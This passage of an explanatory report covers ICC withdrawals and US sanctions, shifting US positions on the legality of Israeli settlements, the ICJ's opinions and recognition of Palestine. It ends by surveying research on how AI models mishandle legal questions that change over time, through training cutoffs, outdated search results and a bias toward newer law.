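- An exit in force ends membership. Burundi reached this stage in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019.

Hungary filed its withdrawal notice on 2 June 2025, so it was due to leave on 2 June 2026. It cancelled the notice on 29 May 2026 and is still a member. If a model's training data ended earlier that month, the data would include the planned exit date but not the cancellation, and the model could easily answer today that Hungary has left.

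The total number of withdrawals is also uncertain. According to Yeni Şafak, Akane told the General Assembly that six states had given notice during the period of her report and that another had since taken steps to leave. In September, Hindustan Times had listed only three formal notices. Akane's figure does not prove that every government that announced a plan to leave has filed its notice. The UN publishes the notices with their dates, so a model can check each country. Libnanews reports that the UN still listed 125 members when they met on 30 November, so none of the recent withdrawals seems to have taken effect.

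Under Article 127 of the Statute, a state that leaves keeps the obligations it acquired as a member, including unpaid contributions. It must continue to cooperate with investigations and proceedings that began before its exit took effect. On that wording, a country that leaves in 2027 would still have to arrest Netanyahu if he visited in 2028, because the case against him began in 2024. It might well refuse, but it would be breaking a legal duty.

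The court can also continue with matters it was already considering. The trial of Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, opened on 30 November 2026, more than seven years after his country left. The charges concern killings in his "war on drugs" during the years when the Philippines was a member.

Once a country has left, the court can no longer rely on that country's membership for jurisdiction over new crimes committed on its territory or by its nationals. The Security Council could still refer such crimes to the court, or the country could accept the court's jurisdiction over them.

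### How could governments change the court's powers?

The US wants the court to have power only over nationals of its member states. US officials present the main licence's six-month term as a chance to negotiate. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls it an ultimatum that would let the Trump administration decide whom the court can prosecute. Member states have discussed exempting soldiers on international missions and clarifying when the court can prosecute serving leaders of non-member states. Diplomats told Reuters on 30 November that there were no concrete proposals to amend the Statute.

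An amendment would change the law itself, but it would be slow. If members cannot agree unanimously, two-thirds of them (84 of 125) must vote for it. A change to the rules on jurisdiction or immunity then takes effect only after seven-eighths (110 states) ratify it. According to Infokava, JusticeInfo thinks a vote could come in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a model should describe any such plan as a proposal.

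A faster option is Article 16, which lets the Security Council pause an investigation or prosecution for twelve months at a time. A pause needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States, Russia and China could not impose one alone, since Britain and France can also veto it and both declared support for the court in October.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, China. They called state consent and respect for officials' immunities "of paramount importance" and agreed that the ICC "must not abuse" its jurisdiction, according to JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue ‘peace declaration’ at historic summit*. The next day Trump went further and said that the three had jointly "condemned" the court, in remarks that IsraelInfo quotes. But the declaration's passage on the ICC contains no explicit finding that the court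 has already abused its powers.

The declaration did not amend the Statute or cancel the arrest warrant for Putin. Putin himself said that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Proposes ICC Protections at Summit With Vladimir Putin*. But customary law depends partly on what states believe the law to be, so lawyers who think that serving leaders have immunity before the ICC may still cite the declaration as evidence. It would be weak evidence, because the three leaders did not specify which immunities they meant.

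### Can a US company's model still cite the court?

The sanctions restrict dealings with the court, and a model that tells a user what an ICC warrant covers is serving the user. IEEPA's exemption for information and informational materials should cover downloading a public judgment from the court's website, even if that counted as receiving a service from the court. Furman's speech ruling also weighs against applying the sanctions here, although it was about people who work with the court, and the government may appeal. The sanctions therefore do not appear to give an American developer a legal reason to remove the ICC from its model's answers, though this does not settle whether the political opposition is a reason to prefer another source.

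A developer that sold the court access to its model would be in a different position, because it would be providing a service to a body under sanctions. National Law Review lists technology and cloud providers among the businesses that need to check their dealings with the court. The software licence might cover such a sale, but the developer would have to check its terms.

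## What follows when a government changes its view of the law?

The United States has reversed its public position on whether Israeli settlements are legal three times since 2019, while the treaty rule at issue has stayed the same since 1949. Settlements are Israeli civilian communities on land that Israel captured in the 1967 war, mainly in the West Bank and East Jerusalem. A developer that based its model's answer on the American position would have had to change that answer in 2019, 2024 and 2025. The International Court of Justice has held since 2004 that the settlements are unlawful.

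### What did each American statement change?

A government can change its legal conclusion, the words it uses in public, or only its policy, and news reports often call any of these a change of "position". The table separates them, and its last column shows what happened to a formal legal opinion the State Department issued in 1978.

| Date | Position | What changed | The 1978 opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
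| April 1978 | The State Department's legal adviser calls settlements "inconsistent with international law" | Nothing; he set out the reasons for an existing view | Issued |
| February 1981 | President Reagan says "they're not illegal" | The wording | Still in place |
| December 2016 | The US abstains on Security Council Resolution 2334, and Secretary of State John Kerry endorses the 1978 conclusion | The wording | Reaffirmed |
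| November 2019 | Secretary of State Mike Pompeo calls settlements "not per se inconsistent with international law" | The legal conclusion | Contradicted, apparently without a formal withdrawal |
| February 2024 | Secretary of State Antony Blinken calls new settlements "inconsistent with international law" | The legal conclusion | In line with it again |
| August 2025 | Ambassador Mike Huckabee says the administration does not think settlements violate international law | The legal conclusion | Contradicted again, apparently without a formal withdrawal |
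| 2026 | President Trump opposes settlement expansion, and the US opposes annexation | Policy only | No known change |

Herbert Hansell wrote the 1978 opinion, *Letter of the State Department Legal Adviser*, for two congressmen who had asked for the legal basis of the government's view. He began with the general law of occupation, which gives an occupying power temporary authority to meet its military needs and keep order. The settlements did not seem to him to be temporary or needed by the army.

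He then turned to Article 49(6) of the Fourth Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty that protects civilians in war. Under that paragraph, an occupying power may not "deport or transfer parts of its own civilian population into the territory it occupies". Hansell thought Israel was doing this by choosing sites for settlements, providing land and helping to pay for them, even though the settlers moved willingly.

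Reagan made his remark in an interview with The New York Times two weeks after he took office. He based it on a UN resolution that Just Security's *Assessing the New U.S. “View” on the Legality of Israeli Settlements* (2019) could not identify. An official later told the newspaper that nobody had repudiated Hansell's opinion because the government's lawyers knew they would have "too much trouble proving" the opposite. In 1988 Reagan's administration voted for a Security Council resolution that applied the convention to the occupied territories, though Israel disputes that the convention applies there.

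For the next 35 years American officials mostly avoided the legal question. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What's Behind Washington's Unsettling West Bank Announcement?* reports that they called settlements "illegitimate" or an "obstacle to peace". This is why descriptions of the record differ. Pompeo (2019) called American statements inconsistent, Just Security calls them consistent apart from Reagan's remark, and *The Trump Administration's Statement on Israeli Settlements* (Sher and Cohen, 2020) describes "variable levels of consistency". Just Security is right about the formal opinion, which stayed in place throughout. But Pompeo has a point about public statements, since nobody listening to officials in 1995 would have learned that their government considered the settlements illegal.

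The Security Council adopted Resolution 2334 on 23 December 2016 by fourteen votes to none, with the United States abstaining. The Council declared that Israeli settlements have "no legal validity" and are a flagrant violation of international law. The abstention let the resolution pass but did not commit the US to its wording, so the claim that "the US voted in 2016 to declare the settlements illegal" is false. Kerry's speech five days later is better evidence of the American view, because he said that nothing since 1978 had affected Hansell's "fundamental conclusion" that the settlements were inconsistent with international law.

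Pompeo rejected that conclusion in 2019, but he said the government was "expressing no view on the legal status of any individual settlement" and that each settlement's legality would depend on the facts. It would therefore be an overstatement to say that the US declared the settlements legal. Just Security points out that he did not adopt Israel's position either, since Israel argues that Article 49(6) prohibits none of its settlements.

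WNYC's *State Department Loosens U.S. Policy On Israeli Settlements In West Bank* reported that the State Department was rescinding Hansell's opinion, but Pompeo's remarks contain no such announcement. One of Pompeo's supporters complained in The Algemeiner's *An Open Letter to Secretary Pompeo on the West Bank* (2019) that the statement "did not expressly reverse or revoke" the opinion. Just Security knew of no opinion that replaced it. The safest description is that Pompeo rejected the opinion's conclusion.

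The Biden administration left Pompeo's statement in place for three years. Hansler, Britzky and Judd report in *Blinken says any expansion of West Bank settlements would be inconsistent* that on 23 February 2024 Blinken told reporters in Buenos Aires that new settlements were "also inconsistent with international law". That July, the State Department said something similar about the Israeli government's support for settlements in general.

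Trump took office again in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order imposing sanctions on violent settlers, as UA.News' *Rubio* notes. This changed policy but did not show his administration's view of the law. Huckabee, his ambassador to Israel, addressed the law that August. JNS's *Huckabee* reports that he said the administration still did not regard the settlements as a violation of international law. He also told Israeli Army Radio that "massive" development of the West Bank would be lawful, according to Middle East Eye's *US does not oppose Israeli development of West Bank settlements, Huckabee says*.

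The White House has not always backed Ambassador Huckabee, even though an ambassador speaks for his government. *Trump didn't oppose UK sanctions on Israeli settlements* (Ravid, 2026) reports that Britain led twelve countries in taking measures against settlements in September 2026, and that the administration did not oppose them. An aide to Huckabee had pushed for a statement from Secretary of State Marco Rubio condemning the measures. *US drafted a memo condemning UK over West Bank sanctions*, a Reuters report published by Ynetnews, says that neither the White House nor the State Department's senior leadership supported the draft, and nobody released it.

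On 28 September the United States told the Security Council that it opposes Israeli annexation of the West Bank (Massoud, 2026, *US opposes Israeli annexation of West Bank*). On 1 December, when reporters asked Rubio whether he would bring back the sanctions on settlers, he said he had no policy announcements (JNS, *Rubio has ‘no policy announcements’ on Judea, Samaria sanctions*). Neither statement is about whether settlements are legal. A government can consistently think that settlements are lawful and oppose annexation because annexation would cause trouble.

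As of December 2026, the most recent clear American statement on whether settlements are legal seems to be an ambassador's remark from sixteen months earlier. A model can report the remark with its date and add that the administration opposes annexation. It should not conclude from Trump's opposition to new settlements that the US considers them illegal again.

### What has the ICJ said about settlements?

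Israel makes two main arguments about Article 49(6). The first is that the rule does not apply in the West Bank. Part of Article 2 of the convention refers to occupation of the territory of a "High Contracting Party", meaning a state that has joined the convention. Jordan held the West Bank from 1948 to 1967, but very few countries recognised it as the lawful sovereign. Israel therefore argues that the land belonged to no party to the convention.

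The ICJ rejected this argument in its advisory opinion of 9 July 2004 on the barrier Israel was building in the West Bank. It reasoned that another part of Article 2 applies the convention to any armed conflict between two parties to it, and Israel and Jordan were both parties when they fought in 1967. The court read the passage about territory as making clear that the convention also covers occupations that meet no armed resistance. Hansell had reached the same result by arguing that the convention mainly protects the people who live in occupied territory, and that they need protection whoever owned the land before.

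Israel's second argument is that Article 49(6) prohibits only forced transfers, and that nobody forces Israelis to move to settlements. The text gives this little support, because the first paragraph of Article 49 prohibits "forcible" transfers of the occupied population, but the sixth paragraph, on the occupier's own civilians, does not contain that word. Just Security also cites the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti, who writes that the rule exists to protect the occupied population, so it does not matter whether the settlers came freely. In 1967 Theodor Meron, then the legal adviser to Israel's Foreign Ministry, concluded that civilian settlement would violate the convention.

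In 2004 the ICJ read Article 49(6) as covering any measures by which an occupying power organises or encourages its own people to move into occupied territory. It found, by fourteen votes to one, that Israel's construction of the barrier in occupied territory was unlawful. The dissenting judge, Thomas Buergenthal of the United States, thought the court had too little information about Israel's security needs. But he agreed that the settlements violate Article 49(6), so his dissent doesn't show that the judges disagreed about settlements.

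The court went further on 19 July 2024, when it answered questions from the UN General Assembly about Israel's policies in the occupied territories. It again found that the settlements violate Article 49(6), this time after examining Israel's financial incentives for people and businesses to move there. The votes were different on different points:

- Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory is unlawful (eleven votes to four).
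- Israel must end that presence as rapidly as possible (eleven to four).
- Israel must immediately stop all new settlement activity and evacuate all settlers (fourteen to one).
- Other states must not recognise the situation as legal or help to maintain it (twelve to three).

Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham and Bogdan Aurescu voted against the first two points but for the third. They agreed that the settlements are unlawful, so it would be wrong to say that "four ICJ judges thought the settlements were legal". But they thought that breaking the rules during an occupation does not by itself make the whole occupation unlawful. In their view, whether the occupation is lawful also depends on Israel's security and on the agreements the two sides have made about negotiations.

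Only Julia Sebutinde voted against the point on settlements. She had also opposed all six measures in the Gaza order of January 2024. She thought the court had a one-sided account of the dispute and should not have answered the questions. She also argued that Israel may have inherited a claim to the territory from British rule before 1948.

Some defenders of the settlements rely on other arguments. The Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs' *The Legality of Israel's Settlements* bases Israel's policy on Article 55 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, an older treaty on occupation that lets an occupier use public land, but only as a temporary administrator. The ICJ found in 2024 that Israel's land policies broke this rule.

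Eugene Kontorovich, the law professor who also supports the US sanctions on the ICC, uses Hansell's own reasoning to argue that the occupation ended in 1994. Hansell wrote that the law of occupation would apply until Israel left or the war ended between Israel and the neighbours concerned, and Israel made peace with Jordan in 1994. But in the peace treaty, Israel and Jordan agreed on their border without prejudice to the status of the territories that came under Israeli military control in 1967.

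Neither advisory opinion binds Israel as a judgment would, and Israel rejects both. Its Supreme Court treats the West Bank as occupied territory but has avoided ruling on Article 49(6), according to Just Security. Israeli judges have approved some settlement activity and stopped some on other grounds, such as private ownership of the land. A model can therefore say that Israeli courts have upheld particular settlements, but not that they have found settlements compatible with the convention.

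ICJ judges do not represent their governments, but their votes can also be mistaken for their governments' positions. The American judge Sarah Cleveland voted with the majority on every point in 2024. Two days before Blinken's statement that February, however, the State Department's lawyer had urged the court not to find that Israel must withdraw immediately and unconditionally. The US could call new settlements unlawful and still oppose much of what the court later decided about the occupation.

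### When does a government's view affect the law?

Governments help make international law, so their opinions matter more than those of an ordinary party to a lawsuit. How much one government's opinion matters depends on whether the rule comes from a treaty or from custom.

The starting point for interpreting a treaty is Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It requires interpreters to consider how the parties have applied the treaty, if their practice establishes that they agree on its meaning. The US can change its own reading of the Fourth Geneva Convention, but it cannot create agreement among the other 195 parties.

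This rule can also be used against the majority's reading of Article 49(6). Israel has never accepted that reading, so it can argue that the parties never fully agreed on it either. In that case the practice of the other states carries less weight, though a court can still use it as supporting evidence under Article 32. The ICJ did not need complete agreement in 2004 or 2024, because it thought the text and purpose of Article 49(6) were enough to settle the question.

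Customary law forms when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe that the law requires or permits it. Lawyers call the behavior state practice and the belief *opinio juris*. Both must be widespread. A single government's statement is one piece of evidence, and it is weaker evidence if that government keeps changing its position.

A government that wants to change a general rule has to claim that the new rule applies generally. Pompeo's statement was especially weak evidence for a new customary rule because he tied it to the "unique facts, history, and circumstances" of the West Bank and said that it did not decide the law for any other part of the world.

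A state that objects to a customary rule while it is forming, and keeps objecting, may not be bound by it. The US could hardly claim this exemption from the rule against settlements, because in 1976 its ambassador to the UN, William Scranton, told the Security Council that substantial Israeli settlement in occupied territory was illegal under the Fourth Geneva Convention. Even a successful objection to the customary rule would not release the US or Israel from Article 49(6) of the convention, which both have joined.

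One country's new position has changed the law before, because other governments followed it. In 1945 President Truman claimed the natural resources of the seabed off the American coast, beyond the waters that states then controlled. Other countries made similar claims, and in 1958 states wrote such rights into a treaty. The ICJ later treated Truman's proclamation as the starting point of the modern law on the subject.

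Few other governments adopted Pompeo's position. In August 2026 Israel invited bids to build more than 1,200 homes in E1, an area of the West Bank east of Jerusalem. The *Joint Leaders Statement on the E1 West Bank Settlement Plan* (2026), published by Spain's foreign ministry, says international law is "clear" that settlements are illegal. The EU took the same position three days later in the EEAS's *Statement by the High Representative on Israel’s E1 West Bank settlement plan* (2026). In November fourteen governments, including Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Indonesia, cited the ICJ's 2024 opinion when they welcomed British and Australian sanctions over settlements, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE, 13 other nations welcome sanctions in response to illegal Israeli settlement* (2026).

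These statements repeat an old view, and politicians may have political reasons for making them. But they are recent evidence that most states still agree, even after the United States twice changed its position in Israel's favour.

### Do powerful states count for more?

The most obvious objection is that the US has more influence than most states. It can veto any Security Council resolution against Israel, and it can penalize others for acting on a legal view. *How Trump Is Helping Normalize Israel’s Settlements in the West Bank*, published by the advocacy group DAWN, argues that American conduct is gradually reshaping the international norm. One of its examples is the US embassy's decision to offer consular services in Efrat, a settlement south of Jerusalem. It argues that other countries may stop objecting if officials treat a settlement like any other Israeli town for long enough.

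International law gives this argument some support. In 1969 the ICJ held that the state practice behind a customary rule should include the practice of states "whose interests are specially affected". The US has argued that this gives extra weight to countries with a lot of experience of war, including itself. On that view, an American reversal on the law of occupation would count for more than a reversal by Iceland.

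But a country can be specially affected by a rule because it needs protection from occupation, or because its army may occupy another country's land. It is hard to see why only potential occupiers should get extra weight. The ICJ's voting also gives little sign that American pressure had weakened the rule. In 2024, fourteen of fifteen judges voted that Israel must stop building settlements and evacuate the settlers, five years after Pompeo said settlements were not necessarily unlawful.

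DAWN's argument is stronger as a description of what happens in practice. The settlements have kept growing despite the court's opinions, and a rule that nobody enforces can lose support over time. If several large states adopted Huckabee's view and held it for years, lawyers would have to take the change seriously. A few American statements, which the next administration may contradict, fall far short of that.

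Some critics go further and argue that the American position is itself illegal. Adalah (2019), a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority, wrote on the day of Pompeo's announcement that it "clearly violates international law". The best support for this view came in 2024, when the ICJ found that states must not recognise as legal the situation created by Israel's unlawful presence. It is debatable whether a general comment on the legality of settlements amounts to such recognition, particularly when the speaker refuses to judge any individual settlement. The case would be easier to make against a government that formally accepted an Israeli annexation.

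### Recognising Palestine is a different kind of act

Britain, Canada, Australia and Portugal recognised the State of Palestine on 21 September 2025, and France did so the next day. More than 150 of the UN's 193 members now recognise it. These announcements were themselves the acts of recognition. Pompeo's and Blinken's statements, by contrast, did not change the legal status of the settlements, so the settlements did not become lawful when Pompeo said that they might be.

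Recognizing Palestine as a state has legal consequences for the government that does so, even without a ruling from the ICJ. That government can deal with Palestine as a state, including by exchanging ambassadors and making treaties with it. Its own courts may have to treat Palestine as a state too.

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether recognition also makes Palestine a state in general. Under the declaratory theory, which most international lawyers prefer, an entity is a state if it has a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states, and recognition only acknowledges that it is one. Under the constitutive theory, recognition by other states is part of what makes an entity a state.

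Critics of recognition often argue from the declaratory theory that the Palestinian government does not control its territory. Supporters can reply that states have accepted new countries with disputed borders and weak governments before, Israel's own borders in 1948 being one example. The recognitions of 2025 strengthen Palestine's claim on either theory, but they do not end this argument. (The ICC did not wait for them, having treated Palestine as a state for its own purposes since 2021.)

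Recognition also did not settle Palestine's borders, which Britain left to future negotiations, or make Palestine a UN member. Membership requires a recommendation from the Security Council, where the US vetoed a Palestinian application in April 2024. The claim that the UN admitted Palestine in 2025 is therefore false, even though several governments announced recognition around the time of a UN conference in New York.

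According to JNS's *Huckabee*, Huckabee told the BBC that the campaign for recognition had led to "disastrous consequences", and argued that a unilateral declaration of a Palestinian state would violate the Oslo Accords. In those agreements, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization promised not to change the status of the West Bank and Gaza before negotiating a final settlement. France and Britain made no such promise, so his argument is stronger against a Palestinian declaration than against French and British recognition.

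The wording of each government's decision still matters. Belgium joined the announcements in September 2025 but said that recognition would take legal effect only once Hamas had released the hostages and no longer governed Gaza. A list of countries that "recognised Palestine in September 2025" may include or omit Belgium, depending on whether the author counted political announcements or only legal recognition.

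## How do AI models get moving legal questions wrong?

A model can get the US position on settlements wrong in two ways. If its training data ends in 2024, it may present Blinken's view as the current one. If its data runs into 2026, it may give Huckabee's view even when a user asks what the US position was in March 2024. Researchers have found that both kinds of error are common in questions about national statutes. Web search corrects some of these errors, but it can also return an old page, a misleading headline or one side's account of a ruling.

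No published study appears to test how models report ICJ or ICC cases as they change, so the evidence comes from related subjects: German and Chinese statutes, overruled American precedents, financial facts and the news.

### Why can a model be out of date even before its cutoff?

Users can learn from a stated cutoff when the training data ends, but not how much of that data is recent. Most web pages stay online for years, so a developer that collects text from the web in 2023 also collects a lot of text from 2016.

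In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on open models, whose training data outsiders can inspect. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages from April 2016 to April 2023. Then they checked which month's versions each model predicted best, and called that month the model's effective cutoff. One model, RedPajama, was trained on a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but it best predicted the versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from versions older than 2023, mostly in copies on other web pages. Developers try to delete duplicates, but they often miss versions of a page that differ by a few words.

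Some older models in the study did match their stated cutoff date. Their developers had used a dataset that included the same March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and these models best predicted Wikipedia's text from that month. Developers can make a model's effective cutoff later by repeating newer text. Few companies publish enough about their training data for outsiders to know whether they do this for legal news.

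*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to five more recent open models and still got dates 37 to 63 months before their real cutoffs. The models may still have learned something from those months, but the older versions of the pages had influenced them more.

Models are especially likely to repeat an outdated legal claim if it was true for a long time. "The ICJ has never held a state responsible for committing genocide" was true until 19 November 2026. Training data that runs to the end of 2026 will contain many years of articles that make this claim and six weeks of articles that correct it.

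New events also start out with little coverage. *LibEvoBench* (2026) measured the effect of this in programming, using 29 dated versions of software libraries. Models' scores on features that had changed between versions fell by 4.8 points across the periods before their cutoffs and by another 8.3 points after them, while scores on unchanged features barely moved. The paper attributes the decline to how much code for each version existed when the models were trained, rather than to the cutoff itself. If legal news works the same way, a model will be fairly reliable on a judgment reported by newspapers around the world and much less reliable on a minor order from the same month. For example, it could easily miss the ICC judges' decision in October 2025 to refuse Israel permission to appeal.

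Other measurements suggest that stated cutoffs can be accurate. *FinCutBench* (2026) tracked models' knowledge of financial facts month by month. For two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.5, knowledge began to decline in the same month that the company gives as the limit of reliable knowledge. For Haiku 4.5, that was February 2025, five months before its training data ends.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) also found that errors on forecasting questions rose sharply at a model's cutoff, which was September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Human forecasters found the earlier and later questions about equally hard, so question difficulty doesn't explain the rise. Forecasting sites tend to ask about prominent events, though, which people write about immediately. Where a developer publishes two cutoff dates, the Haiku result is a good reason to rely on the earlier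 one.

### What year does the model think it is?

A model can also misjudge today's date, because most of what it learned about "now" comes from text written before its training cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they gave models openings such as "In 2024 there" and checked whether the most likely next word was a past-tense verb. They treated the first year for which a model preferred "is" or "will" to "was" as the model's implied present. Across 13 open models, the implied present was on average ten months away from the training cutoff. Second, they asked models for the current year directly, and the models trained to follow instructions gave a year close to the end of their training data.

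A model that has today's date in its instructions, as many products provide, could still write about past events as if they were in the future. In the study, adding the date changed the year the models gave when asked in 94.6% of trials, but it changed the year implied by their verbs in only 1.7%. The finding may not apply to the largest commercial models, since 12 of the 13 models tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. The models were also completing sentences, which is a different task from answering a user's question.

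Getting the current date wrong matters most for deadlines. If a model's data ended in the summer of 2025 and it treated the year as 2025, it would tell a user in December 2026 that Israel had yet to file its defence in the genocide case, months after Israel had filed it.

### Do models stop answering when their knowledge runs out?

Several tests have found that models don't reliably decline to answer when their knowledge runs out, which makes outdated knowledge more harmful. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared models' accuracy on financial facts with how often they claimed to know such facts. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, was no more accurate than guessing on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. Meta gives the model's cutoff as December 2023. The gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge was much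 shorter for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, at three months.

Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't solve the problem, because the model can get the date wrong. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gives its cutoff as September 2021, while OpenAI declares July 2024. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested the model and found that its knowledge ends in September 2023. The model refused 32.2% of questions about events after September 2023, compared with 5.9% for earlier events, but it still attempted about two-thirds of the later ones.

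Models can also answer that they have no information about events that their training data covered. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a GPT-4o version from August 2024 answers that it has no information about any event after October 2023, its official cutoff. The paper gives an example of a model whose knowledge extended past its stated cutoff, and it puts the possible excess at up to a few months. So a model's answer that it has no information about a recent ruling is also weak evidence about what its training data contained.

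None of the models in these three tests is a current flagship, so newer models may do better. But a user still cannot tell from a confident answer about an arrest warrant whether the model learned anything from the month when the relevant events happened.

### What happens when the law has changed?

Statutes are the best-studied case, because official amendments have exact dates. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested five models on 312 questions about German statutes that parliament had amended. An AI model drafted the questions, and two senior law students and a qualified lawyer rejected more than half of the drafts. One question is about a tenant who objects by email in February 2025 to his landlord's notice to leave. Before 1 January 2025 he would have needed a signed letter, but now an email is enough. A model that has learned only the old rule will tell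 him that his objection is invalid.

In 115 of the questions, as in this one, the amendment came after the models' cutoffs. In the other 197, an older version of the law applies because the events happened before the amendment. One of these is about a blood test that a police officer ordered in March 2017, a few months before the law let police order such tests in drink-driving cases without a judge.

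The researchers compared three sources of information: the model's memory, ordinary web search, and a system that took the date from the question and retrieved only the versions of the law in force on that date. They built two variants of this system, so some cells in the table show a range. The table gives the share of answers with a fully correct outcome, excluding 84 harder questions that involve several provisions.

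| Model | Which law applies | Memory only | Web search | Retrieval filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Newer than the cutoff | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer than the cutoff | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older version | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older version | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

The memory-only scores overstate the models' ability, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer and guessing would often produce the right outcome. On the questions about new amendments, no memory-only answer got full marks for its legal reasoning.

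The models had instructions to reply that the information was insufficient if they could not answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so 22 times out of 115, and ChatGPT-5.1 never did. However, the instructions also limited the models to legal texts supplied to them, and the memory-only test supplied none, so following the instructions strictly would have meant refusing every time. Another AI model graded the answers, but a legal expert who scored 192 of them mostly agreed with its grades.

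*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a strong bias in the other direction, towards newer law. China's new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, and the study collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Half applied the Code, and half applied the older statutes, usually because the events had happened before the change. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, received the facts and claims from samples of these cases and had to name the provisions that applied.

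The score is the number of provisions that the model and the court both cited in the same version, divided by the number that either cited. For example, a model that named both of the provisions a court cited but gave one in the wrong version scored 0.5. In their main reasoning settings, all nine models scored above 0.70 when the Code applied and below 0.25 when the older law applied. Citing the Code in place of an older statute accounted for 69% to 94% of errors, depending on the model.

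The models had mostly learned the law they failed to apply. When shown a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or an earlier statute, they answered correctly at least 88% of the time. More reasoning rarely helped. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 0.03 on old-law cases at every level of reasoning effort. A hint about the timing of the law raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from about 0.14 to about 0.5, but Claude Opus 4.6's only to about 0.1.

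A preference for newer law does little harm when someone asks about current law, but it can lead to wrong answers when the question depends on an earlier date, as it often does in international law. For example, the Philippines is no longer a member of the ICC, and a model that applied that status to the years of the alleged killings would wrongly conclude that the court cannot try Rodrigo Duterte.

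Court cases are also difficult because one decision often changes only part of another. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a similar experiment in which models had to update a statute's text by following a legislature's amendment instructions. They produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. Reproducing exact wording is a stricter test than answering a user's question. Still, to describe the warrant for Netanyahu correctly, a model has to combine the decision to issue it with the appeal ruling of April 2025 and two later refusals by the lower chamber. If it misses one of these or gives it too much weight, the answer will be wrong.

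### What can go wrong with web search?

In the German results, searching helped Claude Sonnet 3.7 far more than ChatGPT-5.1 on recent amendments. Both models could choose whether to search and what to search for, which may explain part of the difference.

Search results also tend to favor newer material. On questions where an older version applied, models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the events took place after October 2014 than when they were older. Prior and colleagues found no significant difference without web search. They also cite an experiment in which Fang and others gave passages invented publication dates without changing the text. Language models ranking the passages moved those with newer dates up the list. Such a system would favor Martin's introduction to the Myanmar case, whose date is newer than its text.

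Models can also change a correct answer to a wrong one after reading outdated documents. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites work by Ahmed and others that found this effect, called "stale-document poisoning". A model that has learned of the Myanmar judgment may drop the correct answer if a search returns an article from before the ruling. In the experiment, larger models did better if the text explicitly stated when the old evidence had stopped applying, but news articles seldom include this.

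Models can also make the opposite error and rely on memory when the retrieved text is right. DeepSeek V3.2 may have done this, since the table shows that it got no more than half of the older-law questions right even when the system searched only the versions in force at the time. But the system may sometimes have retrieved the wrong paragraph, so some of these errors may not be the model's.

A model that finds the ruling can still answer incorrectly. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that overruled earlier cases. The test used 236 pairs of cases, and the median opinion was about 17,600 words long. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the overruled case or cases 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%, while the other three models did much worse. Some wrong answers named only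 one of two overruled cases, and others named a case that the opinion only discussed.

The researchers also asked whether the opinion had overruled a particular case, and the correct answer was always yes. GPT-5 wrongly answered no 55 times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times. Both scored 100% when the researchers reversed the question and asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, but a model could get that score by always answering no.

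GPT-5 also did worse on older opinions. It found the overruled case in 82% of the opinions from 1954 onwards but in only 35% of those from before 1882, although the oldest group had just 17 pairs. These models date from mid-2025, and newer ones probably read long documents better. The task was simpler than working out the effect of the ICC's appeal ruling of April 2025, because each opinion stated outright which case it overruled.

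### How reliable are AI assistants on the news?

Most people who ask about a warrant or a genocide case will use an ordinary AI assistant. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested how these assistants handle the news, working with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked them to use the broadcasters' own journalism where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion and separation of opinion from fact.

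They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included claims that the cited page did not support. Another measure, significant accuracy problems, affected 20% of answers, and these included outdated information, according to EBU's press release. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity.

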